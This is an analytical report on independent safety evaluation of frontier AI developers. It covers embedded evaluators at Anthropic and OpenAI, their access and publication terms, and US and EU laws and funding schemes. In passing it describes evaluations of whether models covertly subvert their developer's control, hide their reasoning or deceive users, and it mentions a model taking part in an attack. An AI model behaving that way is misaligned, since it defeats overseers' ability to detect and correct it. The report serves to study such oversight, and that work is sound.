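The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to put such conditions into practice, and METR's Frontier Risk Report as an early use of the standard. Such a standard makes evaluations easier to compare, because readers can see which conditions each evaluator met and which it gave up.

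Some signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. These organisations would benefit from deeper access and more secure funding, and the first condition would exclude some of their potential competitors, such as consulting firms that sell a developer's products. Many other signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have no obvious stake of this kind.

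The third condition might not have changed much in METR's November assessment, from which Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. Intellectual property is an acceptable reason for redaction, and a company can plausibly claim that nearly everything about how it trains models is intellectual property. Any limit on such redactions would depend mostly on the word "critical", and the signatories don't say who should decide what is critical.

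### METR and Accenture inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, on the day the letter came out. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. METR followed on 15 October, when Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The two arrangements differ in most respects that matter for independence.

| | METR | Accenture |
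|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six METR employees | Specialists led by Faculty |
| Scope | The level of risk, incidents and Anthropic's practices | Attacks on models, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards |
| Who pays | METR, from its own funds | Anthropic |
| Access to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Anthropic has promised direct conversations |
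| Unreleased models | Access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but not to the models' architecture | Anthropic has promised a view of models during training |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | More limited rights than METR's, as of October |
| Disputes | METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing its content | Unclear |
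| Duration | Unclear | Both companies plan to invest over five years |

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is an obvious problem for its independence. In December 2025, the companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt products like Claude, so an alarming report about Claude could hurt that business. The partnership appears to break the open letter's rule against other significant business. In its own October statement, Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

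ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic defended its choice by saying Accenture understands how businesses use AI in practice and would apply that knowledge to evaluating Anthropic's models. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) describes a similar deal with OpenAI, under which Accenture would train hundreds of thousands of its workers on ChatGPT Enterprise. Working with both developers makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's goodwill, but gives it a larger stake in clients' confidence in AI products generally.

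*Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, in The Straits Times, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said it would pay for Accenture's work directly because the task was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". For now, the arrangement resembles the usual system in Gujarat, where each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

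David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, although it accepts free access to models. This reply addresses company funding but not personal ties, and the experiment on forensic experts suggests that people can favour a side without being paid for the result. But METR's record counts against a strong bias towards Anthropic. In May it found the company's evidence inadequate, and in November it published conclusions that contradicted the company's August report.

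In September, Anthropic said that embedded specialists would have access "comparable to an employee's" but that the details were still being worked out. By mid-October, only METR had something close to that. Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, and of these, only customer data fits the open letter's exceptions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share this information, after internal approval, when it is important enough to an assessment.

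Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do. It admits the parallel is imperfect. Unlike a bank, Anthropic chose its examiner, METR, and can presumably end the arrangement.

### Trade secrets and the right to publish

Anthropic's terms with METR followed a dispute over publication. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, says Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions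 and limits on access.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a company finds a training method that doubles its rate of progress but also makes models more likely to hide their mistakes. An evaluator can't fully explain the risk without describing the method, and a rival could use the description to catch up. Companies also worry that evaluators' staff could take such knowledge to competitors, which is reasonable when METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

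Anthropic deals with the second problem by isolating METR's embedded team. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what that team sees. As a result, the team can't ask most of its colleagues to check its reasoning, and METR loses some of the internal review that would normally catch errors.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators:

- At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
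- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- At the third, which only METR has reached, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second level.

The first level is similar to OpenAI's 2025 contracts. SecureBio is working under these terms as it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. A company might reasonably want to see how an evaluator handles secrets before sharing more. But SecureBio also knows, while reviewing Anthropic's work, that Anthropic will later decide whether to give it better terms.

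METR started work on its November assessment in August, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. The assessment is therefore not a fair test of the October terms, which limit redactions to a few narrow categories. METR told Reuters that its embedded team's report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work," according to a later version of the story that NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Readers will be able to judge the narrower categories by how much evidence remains in that report.

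### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November and chose four organisations for it: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a research company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In the table, a "checkpoint" is a saved version of a model from partway through its training, and "reinforcement learning" is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

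| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Staff and scope | Six researchers; agreed claims, models and periods | METR sets priorities within the chosen run | OpenAI approves staff and any extra access | Unclear |
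| Who pays | Unclear | METR takes no money from AI companies | No fee; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Access to employees | Only those OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Only researchers OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Unreleased models | Selected models and checkpoints | Checkpoints from the chosen run | At least one, but Transluce can't publish results about it | "Deep access", undefined |
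| Redaction | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Unclear |
| Disputes | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Unclear | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee | Unclear |
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |

Apollo's assessment has the most precise design. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for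 technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it could make the company look bad. Apollo can't inspect withheld information, so it would have to rely on OpenAI to apply that distinction honestly.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. But within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. The choice of OpenAI's largest run is also hard to dismiss as cherry-picking, because a company that wanted an easy result would more likely offer a small or old one. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a second, broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

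Transluce published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's 2025 contracts would have prohibited publishing them without permission. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report any requests that OpenAI refuses. If it can't settle a disagreement with OpenAI's executives, it can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

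The more important restriction is that Transluce can publish results only about released models, though it can study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use. If it found that the internal model deceived its users and the released one didn't, the public report would include only the reassuring result. The board committee would know and could act, but outsiders could not learn of the problem from Transluce. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of deeper work in early 2027.

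Goodfire's assignment looks least like an independent evaluation. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. The blogger thezvi compares the assignment to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down. The work may well be useful, but it adds to OpenAI's safety programme more than it checks the programme's conclusions.

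### Whether the pilots kept OpenAI's promise

Critics said OpenAI had retreated from Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. Old messages are valuable to an evaluator because employees wrote them without knowing an outsider would read them.

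*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, says that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI would therefore know about the contact before the employee could explain a serious concern to the evaluator.

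Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the records or, if it had no access to them, would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but couldn't publish what the engineer had said. This rule keeps rumours and honest mistakes out of the report. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what one of its employees has said, and perhaps which one.

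OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring systems among the resources available, depending on the assessment.

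The critics are right about the access, which Transluce itself says will not be comparable to employee-level or employee-like access. In OpenAI's defence, it called the programme a first phase and gave these evaluators more than its 2025 contracts had promised. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics, called the METR project extremely narrow but thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step. Mother Jones was harsher, objecting that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators can examine and that it set different terms for each of them. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

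As thezvi points out, none of the four OpenAI pilots checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a significant difference between the two programmes, because METR can publish findings about Anthropic's practices. All four pilots could produce good results while a team elsewhere in OpenAI ignored the rules for releasing a model.

### Three dismissed researchers

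OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. All three criticised the November terms, which they thought would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted.

One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that during his last week at OpenAI he had watched outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

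The researchers have seen from the inside how OpenAI deals with evaluators, but they also have a grievance against the company. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping employees from sharing secrets without permission, even with a trusted partner. Nobody can judge the dismissals fairly without knowing what information the three shared and what rules they had been given.

thezvi argues that the dismissals, even if justified, could make other employees more reluctant to help evaluators. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what the rules allow has good reason to say less than they permit. OpenAI's approved list may help, because people on it know they can talk to the evaluators, but everyone else now has a clearer reason to stay silent. The AI Evaluator Forum's fourth condition would not solve this problem, since it protects evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who talk to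 them.

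## Laws and funding schemes that shift control of evaluations

A developer that invites an outside evaluator can change the terms or end the arrangement. A law could prevent that by specifying who sets the pass criterion, who picks the evaluator, who pays and who sees the results. The European Union, California, Illinois and New York now have rules on some of these points, but the rules mostly leave the pass criterion to the developer.

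| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who sets the criterion | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force; the European Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | The developer, subject to the Commission's review | The developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | Usually the developer; the Commission for its own evaluations | The Commission; the public may get a summary |
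| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; criteria for verifiers due by 2028, registration of auditors from 2029 | The state sets criteria for verifiers, who propose their own tests | The company, if it wants an audit | The company | The company |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer | The auditor; the state and the public get a redacted report |
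| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | The developer | Nobody, since the law requires no audit | Developers pay for a state oversight office | The public gets the developer's summaries |

### Europe's two routes to an outside test

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it set their own acceptable level of risk, but they have to explain their criteria and results to the Commission's AI Office.

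The code also requires companies to get independent assessments, with two main exceptions (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). A company can skip outside evaluators if its model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe. It can also skip them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The company first decides for itself whether an exception applies, and the AI Office can question that decision later.

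Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can bypass the developer's choices by evaluating a model itself or appointing independent experts to do it. It can do this to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the information it has obtained is not enough. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission is not required to evaluate any particular model, so most results will still come from tests that developers ran or commissioned.

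### American laws that hold developers to their own policies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, is already in force. Its main requirement, according to the legislature's summary reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), is that large developers publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York will impose much the same duty from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2028. Companies still write their own frameworks under these laws, but the commitments in them become legally binding instead of voluntary, so a company that skips a test its framework requires could face a penalty.

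Illinois adds a yearly audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having no equivalent in California or New York. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it works like this:

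1. The developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.
2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, without redactions. The developer can make it read this on site and can restrict copying and note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.
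4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The audit covers whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether the framework's criteria are good. Suppose a framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model scores 80% on a biology test, and the model scores 75%. An auditor can confirm that the developer followed its rule. Even if the developer had raised the threshold from 70% a month earlier, the auditor could still report compliance, as long as the developer published the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

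The state has less access than the auditor, because the audit provisions entitle officials only to a redacted version, even on request. The developer has to describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, but the auditor has no stated right to dispute one. METR negotiated that right in its contract with Anthropic.

The penalties are also modest. Latham & Watkins put the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and a lower share for larger companies.

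The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the procedure, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill as introduced had also required outside auditors.

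The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the 2025 text and dropped both requirements. The replacement text requires summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A reader could learn from such a summary that an evaluator tested the model for a week, but not how to repeat the test. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new state office can make rules under the law, which might restore some of the lost detail.

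### How California left the criterion to private verifiers

California's SB 813 was far more ambitious in its earlier drafts, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves. In one, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given the developer a defence if someone sued over harm the model caused. In a later draft, a state commission would have written its own standards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described these as minimum standards based on existing law and advanced standards based on emerging best practice.

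Legislators removed the commission and its standards from SB 813 on 24 August 2026, and the governor signed the remaining bill on 9 September. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, but does not require developers to hire one. Organizations that apply propose their own benchmarks and methods. They can charge the company they assess, but their fees can't depend on the result. They must report their methods and funding to the state each year, but do not have to report what they found at any company.

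A developer might hire an auditor because an audit to a recognised standard can count as evidence in a lawsuit, although it doesn't settle the case. This gives companies a reason to get audited, but also to look for an agreeable auditor.

AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors can assess the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California law. They can't audit their own work or assign anyone who had a major role in the audited activity at the company within the past 12 months. They have to list any gaps in the access they received, which would help a reader judge the result, but the law only requires them to give the report to the company. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

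### Promises and proposals in Washington

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord, but OpenAI chose the four evaluators and negotiated separate terms with each.

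A federal law could set the same terms in every state, but the FRONTIER Act is still only a proposal. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* described federal AI legislation as unlikely in the near term and said that the three states had in effect created a national standard. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois law suggests that at least one leading developer is willing to accept an annual audit on these terms.

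### Who could pay for evaluations

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the auditor directly, which the Illinois and California laws both allow. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result removes the crudest conflict of interest, but an auditor that wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

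Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture tests how far the new laws reach. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture is the largest customer for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Illinois bars auditors with a "financial interest" in the developer but does not define the term, so it's unclear whether the ban would cover a large customer. California's AB 1405 is broader and covers any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, so Accenture would have a harder time meeting its standard.

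Philanthropy lets an evaluator work without fees from the developer, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support the field as demand grows. It can also make the evaluator dependent on a donor, who may own shares in AI companies or have strong views about how dangerous AI is. And a grant doesn't remove every tie to the developer. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The inquiry also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

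Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated in 2025 at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the evaluators, who would rotate between companies after a set period.

An evaluator paid this way could criticise one developer without losing its next contract. But the companies would still share an interest in lenient tests. The fund would take advice from industry, among others, when deciding who qualifies as an evaluator and which methods to approve, so by shaping these rules the companies could regain some of the influence they gave up over payments. If contributions were voluntary, companies could also threaten to leave after a harsh report.

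A compulsory levy would prevent developers from withholding money because they dislike a finding. New York will charge large developers to cover the costs of its oversight office, according to BillTrack50 (2026), but the levy pays for administration, not for a programme of model tests. Administration alone can be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that the 2025 version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, excluding the cost of evaluating models.

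Public money, whether from a levy or general taxes, makes evaluators depend on politicians. A government may buy the models it is testing or want its own companies to beat foreign ones. It can also cut the budget of an evaluator that embarrasses it. A levy fixed for several years would reduce the risk of budget cuts but wouldn't affect the government's interests as a customer or as a supporter of its own companies.

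### Objections to compulsory evaluation

The most immediate practical objection is that too few people can do the work. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, opposed SB 813 partly because it set no minimum experience for verifiers and didn't require anyone to validate their methods. It argued that the state should decide which uses of AI need an audit before approving auditors. In the meantime, it said, companies could rely on risk management programmes and on impact assessments, which they would carry out themselves.

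The group has an interest in the outcome, but its point about weak auditors is good because a state's approval could make a poor evaluation look credible. On the other hand, evaluators have little reason to hire and train people until someone has to use their services. Illinois has left about 18 months between signing its law and the first audits. The EU's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator avoids demanding the impossible, but it also means a shortage does the companies little harm.

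Strict independence rules worsen the shortage of qualified evaluators. Many people who know how to train a leading model learned at one of the developers, and some still hold shares they can't sell yet, as Koivula and Tlaie note. California's 12-month rule is a compromise, since a longer ban would prevent more conflicts of interest but also exclude more experts.

Developers also fear leaks, so Illinois lets them keep documents on site and restrict auditors' notes. This is reasonable for documents about a model's training methods, but a developer could apply the same restrictions to thousands of test transcripts. Many could then go unread, as happened with the patients' forms in Study 329. A law could let auditors keep their own notes in a secure room at the developer's office, where another auditor could check them later.

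The Illinois law lets developers release a model without waiting for an audit, so audits need not delay releases, but they may come too late. If a company replaces its main model every three months, an annual audit could find a serious lapse in the release of a model that the company has already withdrawn. An evaluation that must finish before release would catch the problem in time, but it would also delay safe models. A law could limit these delays by requiring early review only for models that cross a capability threshold, although developers would then have a reason to find that their models fell below it.

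Compliance audits could also encourage vaguer frameworks, because a company that promises "appropriate" testing will find it easier to pass than one that promises 40 runs of a named test. This is a serious problem for the Illinois law, since the thresholds in many frameworks were already vague when Stelling and colleagues scored them. But compliance audits are still useful. Anthropic's own review found late tests and poor elicitation, and an auditor could find similar lapses at a company that would rather not publish them. Lawmakers could make the audits more useful by also requiring the auditor to say whether the pass criterion was specific enough for two evaluators to reach the same verdict.

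If a government sets the criterion instead, it may come under political pressure. Lysenko's career and the AD-X2 affair are reasons to take this risk seriously, and a modern government could clear a favoured company's model or fail a critic's. California's abandoned commission would have faced this problem. The Business Software Alliance welcomed the commission's removal and prefers international standards, which no single government controls. But companies also help write those standards, and the process can take years. Letting officials set the criterion but requiring them to publish their reasons, and letting evaluators outside the government report results that contradict the official verdict, would protect against political pressure more directly.

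### Several evaluators with separate backers

Each way of funding an evaluator creates some conflict of interest, which is an argument for using several evaluators with different funders. A levy on developers might fund one, donations another and a foreign government a third. All three would then face pressure to report the same false result only if the developers, donors and government all wanted it.

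Suppose each of three evaluators wrongly passes an unsafe model 40% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will pass it only about 6% of the time, but that figure could be close to 40% if they use the same test or fear the same funder. Three evaluators with the same funder may therefore catch few more unsafe models than one would.

Adding evaluators raises the chance of a false alarm. If three evaluators each wrongly fail a safe model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will fail it about 27% of the time. Whoever sets the pass criteria has to decide in advance whether a single failure should block a release or only lead to further tests.

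The evaluators also need the right to publish whatever they find. Otherwise, a developer could hire three and release only the most favourable report.
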